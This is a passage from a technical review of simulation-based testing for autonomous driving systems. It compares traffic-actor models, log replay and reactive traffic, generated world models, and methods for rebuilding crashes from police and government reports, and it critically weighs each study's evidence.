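| SUMO | 0.47% | 0.73% |
| TrafficBots | 25.07% | 15.26% |

SUMO was far more stable than TrafficBots. Compared with SMART's vehicles, SUMO's left the road about a third as often but collided slightly more often. These results only partly support Liang's conclusion that SUMO is more stable than learned models over long periods.

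A low rate of leaving the road isn't necessarily realistic either. Peng and colleagues also measured this rate in their own recorded scenes and found that 4.4% of real vehicles were outside the mapped driving area at some point, compared with none of the IDM vehicles. Real drivers use driveways and cut corners. A model that holds every car to a lane scores perfectly on this measure because it can't reproduce that behavior.

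### High realism and more collisions

Learned models can also rank differently on the realism score than on collision rate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared SMART with programs that had learned through self-play, in which copies of one program drive all the vehicles and improve by trial and error. A copy gains a point for reaching its destination and loses one for colliding or leaving the road. The programs practised for the equivalent of about 63 years.

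Those rewards don't require a program to drive like a person. Cars that all overtake on the wrong side could still drive together without trouble. To prevent this, the team trained a simple imitator on 30 minutes of human driving, then added a penalty to self-play that grew with the difference between the program's choices and the imitator's. They call the result "spiced" self-play. In the test, each program drove one car through recorded scenes, while log replay controlled all the other road users.

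| Program | Human driving used | Realism score | Collisions it caused | Collisions when it drove every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, fine-tuned | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Plain self-play | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

SMART had the highest realism score but caused more than twice as many collisions as spiced self-play. It still caused fewer than plain self-play, so a higher realism score doesn't always mean more collisions. The score mostly measures whether speeds, distances and turns are distributed as in real traffic. A model can get these right nearly all the time and still fail to brake when it must to avoid a collision, which lowers its score only slightly.

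All three rates are far above those of real drivers. The scenes last nine seconds, so SMART's rate of 1.6% means a collision about every nine minutes of driving, and spiced self-play's rate means one about every twenty. Some of these collisions happened because the recorded cars couldn't make way. An actor that crashes this often is a nuisance for testers, because each of its mistakes can look like a failure of the ADS.

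Programs trained by plain self-play also drove too fast. They completed a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the spiced programs. In 23% of their collisions, a vehicle's speed changed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injuries become much more likely. With the human data, that share was 2%. Using more than 30 minutes of data didn't raise the realism score further, and in the 200 most difficult scenes the spiced programs caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show how the programs would interact with real people.

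Plain self-play scored 0.680 and SUMO scored 0.653, but two studies evaluated them separately, possibly with different editions of the score, so the higher number isn't proof that plain self-play is more realistic.

### The same planner in different traffic

For an ADS developer, the realism of the actors matters most if it changes the test result. Peng and colleagues checked this with nuPlan, a benchmark in which planning software drives through scenes based on recordings. The original uses IDM actors. Their version, nuPlan-R, replaces the most important ones with a learned model. A formula picks those that are close to the ego vehicle, differ from it in speed or are heading in a different direction, and the rest follow the recording. Planners earn up to 100 points for avoiding collisions, making progress and driving comfortably. On the set of difficult scenes, the scores changed as follows:

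| What drives the ego vehicle | Type | With IDM actors | With learned actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded human path | Human | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Mostly rules | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.4 | 51.1 |
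| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.8 | 46.1 |

Replacing IDM actors with learned ones changed the top-scoring planner from PDM-Hybrid to Diffusion-Planner. All three rule-based planners lost points, and four of the five learned planners gained. On a random set of scenes, where other road users matter less, PDM-Closed lost only one point.

Peng and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is fairer, and some of their evidence supports this. The distribution of times to collision and the variety of paths were both much closer to the recordings in their traffic than in traffic with IDM actors. The benchmark with IDM actors also gave an odd result, in which the path that a real driver took through a scene scored worse than that of a simple program.

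Another explanation for part of the shift is that PDM-Closed has an advantage among IDM actors, because they follow the same formula as the 15 IDM variants it tries out when planning. The learned planners have a similar advantage in nuPlan-R, where the actors come from a model trained on the same kind of recordings. The human path has the greatest advantage, because many of the other vehicles still do exactly what they did when the person drove it.

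Distelzweig and colleagues tested this more broadly by putting the same planners into eight kinds of traffic. They used 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's dataset. A planner got no points for any scene in which it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its destination. The self-play programs are their own, and one can drive in different styles.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Log replay | Aggressive self-play | Cautious self-play |
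|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 29.2 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| SMART | 28.1 | 33.8 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
| Self-play | 45.1 | 59.5 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 |

The self-play planner did best among copies of itself and lost 14 points among IDM actors. SMART did best among recorded drivers, whom it had been trained to imitate. Both results suggest that a planner's score partly measures how well it is fitted to the behavior of the traffic around it. But this fit is not the only factor, since the self-play planner beat PDM-Closed in all these kinds of traffic, even among IDM actors.

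Cautious traffic was the hardest for PDM-Closed and SMART, probably because cautious drivers wait and block the road, so the planner runs out of time before it reaches its destination. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it can't get around them. A tester who only made the actors more aggressive would have missed this weakness.

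## Tests built from recorded driving

A tester who starts from a recording of real traffic doesn't have to choose the road and the actors separately. The road is real, and so are the movements of the other road users on it. Problems arise when the ego vehicle does something the driver of the recording car didn't do.

### From sensor data to a runnable scenario

The recording car carries cameras and usually a lidar. In nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, six cameras cover all directions around the car. Human annotators or a detection program draw a 3D box around each road user, frame by frame. A tracking program then links the boxes that belong to the same road user into a track, which records where that car or pedestrian was at each moment, which way it faced and how fast it moved. The tester then aligns the tracks with a lane map of the area.

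To turn a recording into a test, the tester picks a stretch of perhaps 8 to 20 seconds and a moment at which the ADS takes over. The simulator replaces the recording car with the ego vehicle, at the same position and speed, and turns the recorded tracks into actors.

For an end-to-end system, the simulator must also supply camera images from places where the recording car never was. Many recent simulators compute these images from a 3D reconstruction of the scene. A common technique is Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then compute an image from a slightly different position. It stores each vehicle's blobs separately from the background so that the simulator can move the vehicle.

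The road and the traffic in such a scenario match. If drivers slow down for the hedge on the bend, the recording contains the bend, the hedge and the lower speed. A tester who combined an imported map with a driver model would have to add the hedge and get the model to slow down for it. An unselected recording also contains tight and wide gaps in the proportions in which they occurred, so the tester doesn't have to estimate the frequencies in the risk sum separately, at least for that route and hour. Researchers often lose these proportions when they select their data. *TrafficGen*, for example, discarded all scenes with fewer than eight road users, which makes quiet roads too rare.

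Recorded tracks contain errors. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replayed traffic from the nuPlan dataset and found that, at a given moment, 2.25% of the recorded road users overlapped with another. Real vehicles don't crash nearly that often, so most of the overlaps must have occurred because the boxes representing the road users were too large or slightly out of place.

Tracks also have gaps, because a recording car can't see through other vehicles. In Waymo's motion dataset, only 30% of the tracks last more than 10 seconds and only 12% cover the whole scene, according to *TrafficGen*. A motorcycle hidden behind a truck enters the recording only when the recording car first sees it. If the ego vehicle in the simulation stops a little further to the left, where it should see the motorcycle two seconds earlier, the road behind the truck is still empty.

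### Replayed cars that don't brake

Suppose the recording car drove at 12 m/s and another car followed 18 metres behind at the same speed, a normal gap of 1.5 seconds. The ADS drives at 10 m/s instead. In log replay, the follower keeps its recorded speed, gains 2 metres every second and hits the ego vehicle after nine seconds, even though the ADS's only fault was driving a little slowly. If the ADS drove at 11 m/s, the crash would come after 18 seconds, so the ADS would pass a 12-second test and fail a 20-second one.

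In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. The team, from Tongji University in Shanghai, reconstructed street scenes from nuScenes and had four end-to-end planners drive through 55 of them for up to 12 seconds each. Each planner had three starts per scene, one as recorded and two with random changes of up to 30 centimetres sideways and 1 m/s in speed. The team ran each start once with log replay and once with reactive traffic. Four replay runs were lost to technical faults, leaving 656 pairs of runs to compare.

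In the reactive version, each recorded vehicle keeps to its recorded path and speed until the ego vehicle or another vehicle blocks its way. The IDM, the car-following formula from the previous section, then makes it brake. Once the way is clear, the vehicle speeds up to get back on its recorded schedule. It never changes lanes or swerves. Pedestrians repeat their recorded movements in both versions.

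A collision counted as the planner's fault unless the ego vehicle was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table gives the number of episodes with each kind of collision.

| Planner | At fault, log replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, log replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
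| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Under log replay, between 39 and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Most of these collisions weren't the planner's fault, and 98% of the ones that weren't were rear-end collisions. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of these cases, so sudden braking explains few of them. In one episode, UniAD drove more slowly than the recording car had, and the car behind hit it after 5.75 seconds. In reactive traffic, the car behind braked and the episode ran to its end.

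Reactive traffic reduced the number of episodes with a not-at-fault collision from 195 to 9. Part of this drop comes from the method itself, because the simulated drivers react instantly and can brake at 9 m/s² in an emergency. Li and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. Still, the drop is so large that log replay almost certainly caused the collisions in most of the 195 episodes.

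The evidence on at-fault collisions is much weaker. According to the paper's abstract, log replay is "under-counting collisions caused by the ego itself". The count did rise from 113 in log replay to 139 in reactive traffic, but the 95% confidence interval for this increase of 4 percentage points runs from −2 to +10, so the data are compatible with no change. All four planners had more at-fault collisions in reactive traffic, but each planner's interval also includes zero. The statement in the results section that these collisions "do not change significantly" is a better summary than the one in the abstract.

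Log replay may undercount at-fault collisions. Under the team's protocol, an episode ends when vehicles collide, so if a replayed car hits the ego vehicle after five seconds, the planner can't make a mistake in the other seven. As a rough check, we can exclude episodes with a not-at-fault collision. At-fault collisions then occurred in about 25% of the remaining episodes under log replay (113 of 461) and 21% in reactive traffic (139 of 647). The totals suggest that a few episodes had both kinds of collision, which would lower the log-replay share slightly. The planners don't seem to have driven worse in reactive traffic, but they had more time to cause a collision. They may also have had more vehicles to hit, because the reactive version adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving nearby.

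The four planners ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although planners next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate. A tester could have used log replay to find out which planner drives best, but a crash rate estimated that way would have been far off.

On 20 of the scenes, the team also replaced all recorded vehicles with three reactive IDM cars. This changed whether a collision occurred in 52% of UniAD's episodes and 45% of TransFuser's, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated the original set-up. The IDM cars were fewer than the recorded vehicles and also behaved differently, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

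### Crashes that come from the pictures

A reconstruction gets worse as the ego vehicle moves away from the recorded path, because no camera recorded the scene from there. Li and colleagues repair the images with a trained restoration program. They also mark each step of an episode as trustworthy or not, based on how well a planner detects other road users. UniAD kept at least 94% of its detection performance up to 3 metres from the path, so the team trusts the images for UniAD within 3 metres and 10° of the recorded path. The limit for VAD is 2 metres. The team applies UniAD's limit to the other two planners, because it couldn't measure their detections.

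By this standard, 78% of all steps were trustworthy, but only 64% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened during such steps. A bad image is therefore a possible cause of about 50 of the 139 collisions. The standard is lenient because it compares images off the path with computed images on the path, not with photographs. In a separate comparison on 17 scenes, UniAD had a detection score of 0.38 with the real photographs and 0.27 with AETHER's images from the same positions.

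Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, showed how much a single badly rendered car can matter. They took nine scenes recorded by Waymo and removed all moving traffic except one car. In different runs, this car cut in ahead of the ego vehicle, approached it head-on or stood still facing it. An ordinary reconstruction contains only the sides of the car that the recording vehicle captured, so surfaces are missing or smeared when the simulator turns the car around. The researchers therefore generated a complete 3D car from one recorded image and put it in the same place, with the same bounding box and motion controls.

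The planner, GTRS-Dense, finished 12 of 54 runs without a collision with the ordinary reconstruction and 34 of 54 with the complete car, a difference of 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 26 to 56). Two existing car generators gave between 30 and 33 collision-free runs, so the gain comes mainly from showing a whole car rather than from this particular method.

The far side of the complete car is a guess, so in that respect the car is less faithful to the recording. The experiment also doesn't show that 34 is the right number, because nobody drove the planner towards the real car. The other 20 runs may contain the planner's own mistakes, remaining flaws in the picture, or both.

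### What a collision rate means when actors react

Replacing log replay with reactive actors helps only if the actors react plausibly. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether they do. They used a planner to propose alternative paths for the ego vehicle, the car that made the recording, in scenes from nuPlan. They kept paths that differed clearly from the recorded one and created a conflict that the other drivers could still avoid, and they checked the results by hand. This left 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle turns a different way, shifts sideways or changes its speed. The ego vehicle follows its new path whatever the other actors do, and a learned driver model moves those actors without knowing the path in advance.

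With log replay, the ego vehicle and an actor collided in 83% of these scenes. The researchers had picked paths that conflicted, so this figure doesn't estimate the collision rate in ordinary tests. The table compares six learned models. Collisions count only if the actor was at fault, and log replay has 0.98 such collisions per scene.

| Model | Average distance from recorded positions | Collisions per scene when the model drives every vehicle | Collisions per scene when the ego vehicle departs from the recording |
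|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better realism doesn't necessarily bring better reactions. Their comparison of MTR and CTG supports this well. CTG stays closer to the recordings and scores higher on realistic speeds and accelerations, yet its actors collide with the ego vehicle four times as often as MTR's. Their other example is weaker, because although CATK scores slightly better than SMART on realism and slightly worse on reactions, the gap amounts to about two collisions in 2,636 scenes. The three models closest to the recordings have the fewest collisions, so realism scores are of some use, but MTR, the furthest from the recordings, comes within 4% of the best.

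SMART has eleven times as many collisions when it no longer drives the ego vehicle. A model that drives every vehicle can coordinate them, so its actors never have to react to an unexpected move. However, the scenes also became harder, because the ego vehicle's new paths lead into conflicts, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A low collision count doesn't prove that actors are humanlike, since an actor that stops whenever the ego vehicle comes near would also have a low count. No recording shows what the real drivers would have done, because the ego vehicle didn't take the new path in reality.

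*Apollo World* (Baidu's World Model Team, 2026) tested reactive actors with the driving software from Baidu's robotaxis. On ordinary scenes, 92.3% of runs with log replay and 98.9% of runs with learned actors were free of collisions. On a second set of scenes, made up of traffic conflicts, every run with log replay ended in a collision, while 93.7% of runs with learned actors had none. Log replay produced far fewer collisions on Baidu's ordinary scenes than in AETHER. A commercial ADS may drive more like people do, though the scenes also differ.

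In *Apollo World*, the tester can set how aggressive the actors are. On a selection of scenes with dense interactions, the share of collisions with the ego vehicle changed as follows:

| Setting of the actors | Collisions with the ego vehicle |
|---|---|
| Conservative | 2.1% |
| Default | 3.8% |
| Aggressive | 15.6% |

These figures show how much the actors alone can change a result. If the ADS had to stay below 5%, it would pass with two of the settings and fail with the third. The figures come from an offline evaluation, so they probably don't show how often Baidu's robotaxi would crash.

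The default setting gives each actor its single most probable movement, so if 95% of drivers would yield in some situation, the default actor always yields. A tester who wants a crash rate needs a mixture of settings that matches local drivers. In an example with invented shares, if 70% of encounters are with conservative actors, 25% with default ones and 5% with aggressive ones, the collision rate is 3.2%. If the conservative share falls to 60% and the aggressive share rises to 15%, the rate is 4.6%. A passing result therefore depends on the shares, which somebody has to measure on real roads.

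*Apollo World* can also check each actor's movement before it happens and have a simple planner take over if the movement would cause a collision or take the actor off the road. The team switched this check off when measuring the actors. The check prevents senseless crashes, but it also prevents realistic ones in which a driver wouldn't have braked.

Baidu's team acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable evaluation model for "distinguishing policy errors from unrealistic responses by simulated agents". A tester can narrow down the cause of a crash by rerunning it with log replay, with conservative actors and with aggressive ones. If the ego vehicle hits a crossing car in all three runs, and the images were trustworthy at the time, the planner is the likely cause. If it crashes only with aggressive actors, the tester has to find out whether real drivers behave like that before counting the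 crash against the ADS.

### Too few dangerous moments

Even with perfect actors, the curse of rarity from the first section remains. nuPlan has more than 1,000 hours of driving, or about 25,000 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. At the human rate of 77 police-reported injuries per 100 million miles, a dataset of that size would contain about 0.02 injuries on average, or one injury in about fifty such datasets.

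Crash reports are one source of rarer events. Other methods start from ordinary recordings or videos and add what is missing, but keep less of what was recorded.

*TrafficGen* generates new traffic on a recorded map. It divides the lanes into areas about 5 metres across and calculates how likely each is to contain a vehicle. It picks an area at random according to these probabilities, then picks the vehicle's exact position, heading, speed and size. It recalculates the probabilities after placing each vehicle, because each one affects where the next would plausibly be. When it has placed enough vehicles, a second part of the model generates their paths. A tester can also keep the recorded vehicles and use the program to extend tracks that end early.

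The result is a real road with generated vehicles on it. Over nine seconds, 7.5% of these vehicles collided with another vehicle when the program planned the whole path at once, and 4.9% did when it replanned every second. Both rates are far higher than in real traffic.

Models trained on ordinary traffic produce mostly uneventful scenes, along with some collisions caused by their own mistakes. These mistakes are hard to tell apart from real danger. For example, 3.4 to 3.9% of the moving vehicles produced by the generator in *Apollo World* faced against the direction of their lane. A driver on the wrong side of the road is a valuable test if intended, but nothing in the scene shows whether it was intended or an error.

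### Searching from ordinary video

Tian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, search videos of uneventful driving for situations that could be dangerous for an autonomous driving system (ADS). They reason that an ADS makes different mistakes from people, so it may fail in situations that people handle easily. In their example, a driver comes up behind a very slow car and overtakes it. In the same situation, the ADS Apollo mistook the slow car for a stationary one and planned to go around it. The plan never worked because the car kept moving, and Apollo was stuck behind it for a long time before finally hitting it.

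The program LEADE turns a video into a test. Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, couldn't take video as input at the time, so LEADE first picks out the important frames. If a car moves steadily, its position and speed in one frame lie halfway between those in the frames before and after. Where they don't, the car has braked, turned or sped up, and the program keeps that frame. A multimodal model then describes in general terms the type of road, the road users, their positions relative to the camera car and what each of them does, such as changing lanes. Finally, the model follows some solved examples to write a script with specific positions and speeds.

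A two-layer search then changes the script. The outer layer looks for versions in which the ego vehicle behaves as differently as possible from the human driver in the video. When the outer layer finds a failure, the inner layer varies the other vehicles' paths to test whether the ADS fails in this kind of situation generally or only at one exact set of values. The search found ten types of safety violation in Apollo, only three of which earlier tools had found.

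Unlike a scenario that a search invents from nothing, the video comes with some evidence that the situation is manageable, because a person got through it safely. But every change the search makes weakens this evidence. LEADE keeps only a general description of what each road user did, and "a car changes lanes ahead of the ego vehicle" is true whether the gap is 20 metres or 5. In the cut-in example from the previous section, an attentive driver needed 7.1 metres, so a safe drive with a 20-metre gap does not show that a 5-metre gap is manageable. The exact shape of the road is also lost, since the description records only its type.

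### Generated worlds

A world model departs furthest from a recording, because it generates what the sensors would register as the ego vehicle drives. Waymo (2026) announced one on 6 February, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. It can therefore show things that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, and the company's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and an elephant on the road.

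Engineers control the model in three ways. They can give it driving inputs to show what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and what other road users do. They can also describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words.

The driving inputs address the problem that limits reconstructions. Waymo says that reconstructed scenes break down visually when the new route is too different from the recorded one, whereas its model remains realistic because it generates whatever the cameras didn't see. This is plausible, and the 2- and 3-metre limits in AETHER show how small a deviation can cause difficulty. But the further the ego vehicle strays from the recorded route, the more of its surroundings are invented. Gaps in a reconstruction are visible as blur and holes, while a generated wall looks as solid as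 a recorded one, even if the real street has a driveway there with a car coming out.

Waymo can also convert video from a dashcam or phone into a simulation with camera and lidar data. The company calls this the most realistic and factual use of the model, since it starts from actual footage. Testers can use it to simulate places where no Waymo car has driven, such as roads in Norway, and in principle the many near misses that people film. However, a single forward-facing camera doesn't record lidar data or what is beside and behind the car, so the model has to generate both. It also has to estimate distances from the video. Errors in these estimates matter most in near misses, where a difference of a metre can determine whether the vehicles collide.

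A scene that begins as a written description is not based on a recording. Because engineers can control the layout, this is less of a problem for the images than for the behavior. If an engineer places a truck across both lanes, the tester knows exactly what the scene is for. But a reckless driver whose movements are chosen by an engineer is a scripted actor, and lifelike images don't make those movements any more typical. A large collection of videos doesn't show how often anything happens either, because people are far more likely to film and share a tornado than an uneventful drive to work.

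Waymo's announcement shows video clips of the results but doesn't measure how closely they match real sensor data. Such measurements are possible for ordinary scenes. *Apollo World* also generates camera and lidar data, and Baidu's team compared them with recordings of 200 scenes that the generator hadn't seen in training. The generator received the first recorded frame and the correct positions of all road users, then produced ten seconds of data. The team measured the Chamfer distance between the generated and recorded lidar points, which is based on how far each point in one set lies from the nearest point in the other. It was 0.28 metres for a slow version of the generator that needs 35 computing steps, and 0.33 metres for the four-step version that can respond to an ADS as it drives.

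## Tests rebuilt from crash reports

Police and government databases contain reports of thousands of crashes, which recordings of ordinary driving almost never capture. Each report describes a real crash, so testers know the situation can occur. However, most reports don't include the paths the vehicles took before the impact, so anyone simulating the crash has to get those paths from somewhere else.

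### What a crash report contains

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* takes its cases from CIREN, a US government database. In one example, a Volkswagen was travelling west on a two-lane road on a cloudy, dry day. The driver of an oncoming Chevrolet reportedly fell asleep and drifted across the centre line, and the cars collided head-on, slightly offset. The Volkswagen spun about 170° anticlockwise and came to rest off the north edge of the road, facing east-southeast.

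The summary describes precisely what happened after the impact but omits the speeds and the angle of drift before it, and whether the Volkswagen's driver braked. If the Chevrolet drives at 20 m/s and moves 1.75 metres sideways between crossing the centre line and hitting the Volkswagen, this takes 2.5 seconds at an angle of 2° and 0.8 seconds at 6°. Both angles are consistent with the summary, but an ego vehicle in the Volkswagen's place that needs one second to react would have time to brake only at 2°.

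*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) uses federal records of fatal crashes. Each record begins as a police report, which state analysts check and standardise. The finished record has 1,000 to 1,500 fields, including the coordinates of the site, the type of junction, the weather, the point of impact on each vehicle and a category for each vehicle's movement, such as "going straight" or "turning left". Some fields are subjective, many records are incomplete, and none gives a vehicle's path second by second.

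California requires manufacturers of automated vehicles to report, within ten days, any collision on a public road that causes death, injury or property damage. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details from 970 of these reports. The model found no speed for the automated vehicle in 76% of them and none for the other party in 88%. It found no lane position in 76% and 78%, respectively. The model may have missed some of these details, but Alam and colleagues conclude that the reports are good for identifying the broad type of crash but poor for reconstructing how the vehicles moved.

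### From text to a moving crash

AC3R, an early tool for turning police reports into simulations, came out before large language models were good enough for the job. It uses older language-processing software to extract the road users and their actions, then applies fixed rules to turn the actions into paths. *Automatically Reconstructing Car Crashes from Police Reports for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2019) reports that this produces accurate simulations in minutes. The published code, *AC3R Demo*, places the roads and cars on a plain grid in the simulator BeamNG, not on a map of the crash site. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, AC3R can handle only simple crashes, such as one car running into the back of another. It also relies on the rigid wording of police reports.

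A path made for one road may not fit another. *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a left turn. Suppose a car drives north and turns left onto a road with one lane in each direction, each 3.5 metres wide. If traffic keeps right, the westbound lane is on the far side, and its middle is 5.25 metres from the near edge of the road. If the road instead has two such lanes in each direction, that same point is in the middle of an eastbound lane. A car that follows the old path finishes its turn facing oncoming traffic, and the simulation shows a different accident from the one in the report.

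SoVAR avoids this by storing the action ("turn left") and calculating a new path for each road. GPT-4 first extracts ten details from the report, including the number of lanes, the speed limit and what each road user did. SoVAR then searches the simulator's map for roads of the same type with enough lanes. For each road, it lists the conditions that the paths must satisfy and passes them to Z3, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of equations and inequalities.

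One of the team's examples resembles the left turn from the first section. A car going north turns left on a green light and collides with a car going south. The main conditions are:

- Each car starts in its own lane and moves in that lane's direction.
- The path of the turning car bends to the left.
- Each car keeps a constant speed, no higher than the speed limit.
- Both cars reach the same point, inside the area where their paths can overlap, at the same time.

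Many pairs of paths satisfy these conditions. If the car going south starts 45 metres from the collision point at 15 m/s, it arrives after three seconds. The turning car could start 24 metres away at 8 m/s or 18 metres away at 6 m/s, and both fit the report. The conditions also exclude much of what happens in real crashes, because they don't allow either driver to speed, brake or hesitate. Guo and colleagues assume that details missing from a report weren't crucial to the accident, and SoVAR fills them in with default values. This assumption is hard to believe, because speed is the detail most often missing from the California reports.

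The language model was clearly better than AC3R's text processing. The table shows how often each program extracted a detail correctly, and includes figures for a newer tool from *AccidentSim* (2025).

| Detail in the report | AC3R | SoVAR | AccidentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lanes | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| Type of road | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| What each road user did before the crash | 44% | 76% | 93% |
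| Type of crash | 12% | 91% | 88% |

These figures measure how well the programs read the reports. Nobody knows the paths the real cars took, so the figures can't measure how closely the simulated cars follow them.

The team tested how well crashes transfer to other roads by taking 50 reports for each of three road types and trying each report on three roads of a San Francisco map. The simulation reproduced the type of crash without breaking lane rules in 93% of attempts at crossroads, 82% on straight roads and 73% at T-junctions. AC3R failed in every attempt because it can't adapt its paths to a given map.

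Guo and colleagues then built tests for Apollo from 200 reports. They put Apollo in the place of each road user in turn, while the others followed their calculated paths. Apollo had 25 collisions, compared with 4 when the other road users followed random paths. In some collisions, Apollo turned without yielding or didn't slow down for a car pulling out of a parking area. The team doesn't blame Apollo for the collisions in which the other road user was driving on the wrong side of the road or turned left from the right-hand lane.

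The comparison with random paths doesn't show that the crash reports made the difference. SoVAR calculates the actor's path so that the actor meets the ego vehicle at a set place and time, whereas an actor on a random path will often miss it. Random paths with the same timing would have been a fairer comparison.

We also can't conclude that Apollo drove well in the tests that ended without a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle crosses the actor's path at 10 m/s, the actor drives at 15 m/s, and both cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. They collide only if the ego vehicle reaches the crossing less than 0.63 seconds before the actor or less than 0.42 seconds after it. Apollo chooses its own speed, so it might arrive a second late and avoid the collision without detecting the danger.

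### Rebuilding the crash site

Salsabil and Elbaum's program, TRACE, recreates each crash at the location where it happened. One of their cases is a crash in Petersburg, Virginia, recorded at 37.2281° north and 77.4018° west. The program first checks that a record contains coordinates, the type of road and a category for the vehicles' movements. This check does not require a speed. Salsabil and Elbaum's benchmark includes only crashes between two vehicles.

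The program downloads the OpenStreetMap roads around the coordinates and trims the map so that CARLA can load it more easily. A tool included with CARLA then converts the map to the OpenDRIVE format. The conversion keeps the lane widths and curves but discards all height information, so hills become flat and the program has to reject sites with bridges or tunnels.

Flattening a hill in the simulation can change the result of a test. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² on level ground can brake at only about 4.4 m/s² on a 6% downhill slope, so it needs about 45 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40. Flattening the road also removes any crest that kept the real drivers from seeing each other.

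The program also has to change the map so that a crash can happen. CARLA stores a road as separate segments and doesn't let vehicles cross solid lines or drive against the traffic, which rules out most head-on collisions. TRACE merges the segments into a single road with several lanes, so that the actor can make the mistake of moving into the oncoming lane. However, an ADS that plans its route from the same map might also treat that lane as available.

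Before going on, the program compares the distances between five points on the original map with those on the converted one. It rejects the map if the distances differ or if the crash location isn't on a road.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then estimates where each vehicle started. Given the record and the nearby stretches of road, it works backwards from the impact using the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events. The program checks that each starting position is on the road and that the vehicle faces the right way. If either check fails, it sends the error back to the model for another attempt.

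Salsabil and Elbaum argue that a model trained on so much data can fill the gaps in a crash record. The checks rule out impossible starting positions, but a plausible position can pass and still be wrong. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the program could accept a start 40 metres from the crash, which would give an ego vehicle two seconds to respond to the car, or 120 metres away, which would give it six.

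Finally, the program draws a path from each starting position to the crash location and runs the simulation. It can't use CARLA's own route planner, which doesn't produce illegal manoeuvres. To count as a reconstruction, a simulated crash has to meet three conditions:

- It happens within 5 metres of the reported location.
- The point of impact on each vehicle is within two clock positions of the reported one, with 12 at the front and 6 at the rear.
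- Each vehicle turns left, turns right or goes straight, as reported.

The limits are loose because drivers often swerve at the last moment and nobody records it. Five metres is more than the width of a lane, so a simulated crash can happen in the wrong lane and still count as a match. Allowing two clock positions either way accepts five of the twelve, so an impact near the front corner counts as a match for one in the middle of the front.

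Salsabil and Elbaum started with 100 randomly chosen records:

| Stage | Crashes left | Reasons for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 | |
| Map built | 65 | 17 had unsupported height differences, 10 lacked information, 8 had inconsistent locations |
| Crash reproduced | 52 | 13 simulations produced no collision |

The losses aren't random, because the program removes crashes at bridges and tunnels, and the 13 simulations without a collision may include some of the more complicated manoeuvres. Of the 52 remaining crashes, 23 were head-on, 19 were at an angle, 2 were sideswipes and 5 were of other kinds. Only 3 were rear-end collisions. Thirty-six crashes happened away from junctions, eight at T-junctions and eight at crossroads. The set contains no roundabouts, pedestrians or cyclists. Salsabil and Elbaum offer the scenarios for others to use but report no results from running an ADS in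 them.

### Moving the crash or keeping the site

Guo and colleagues move a crash to many roads, while Salsabil and Elbaum keep it on the original one. Moving the crash produces more tests from each report and shows whether an ADS fails generally or only on one road. It also lets a developer in San Francisco use a report from rural Virginia.

However, the site may have helped cause the crash. Suppose a driver pulls out in front of another car because a sharp bend hides the main road. If SoVAR moves the crash to a straight road in San Francisco, the ego vehicle can see the other car from much further away, so the test is easier than the real situation. TRACE keeps the bend, but its maps don't include hedges or crests, so it would also lose the obstruction if one of those had blocked the view.

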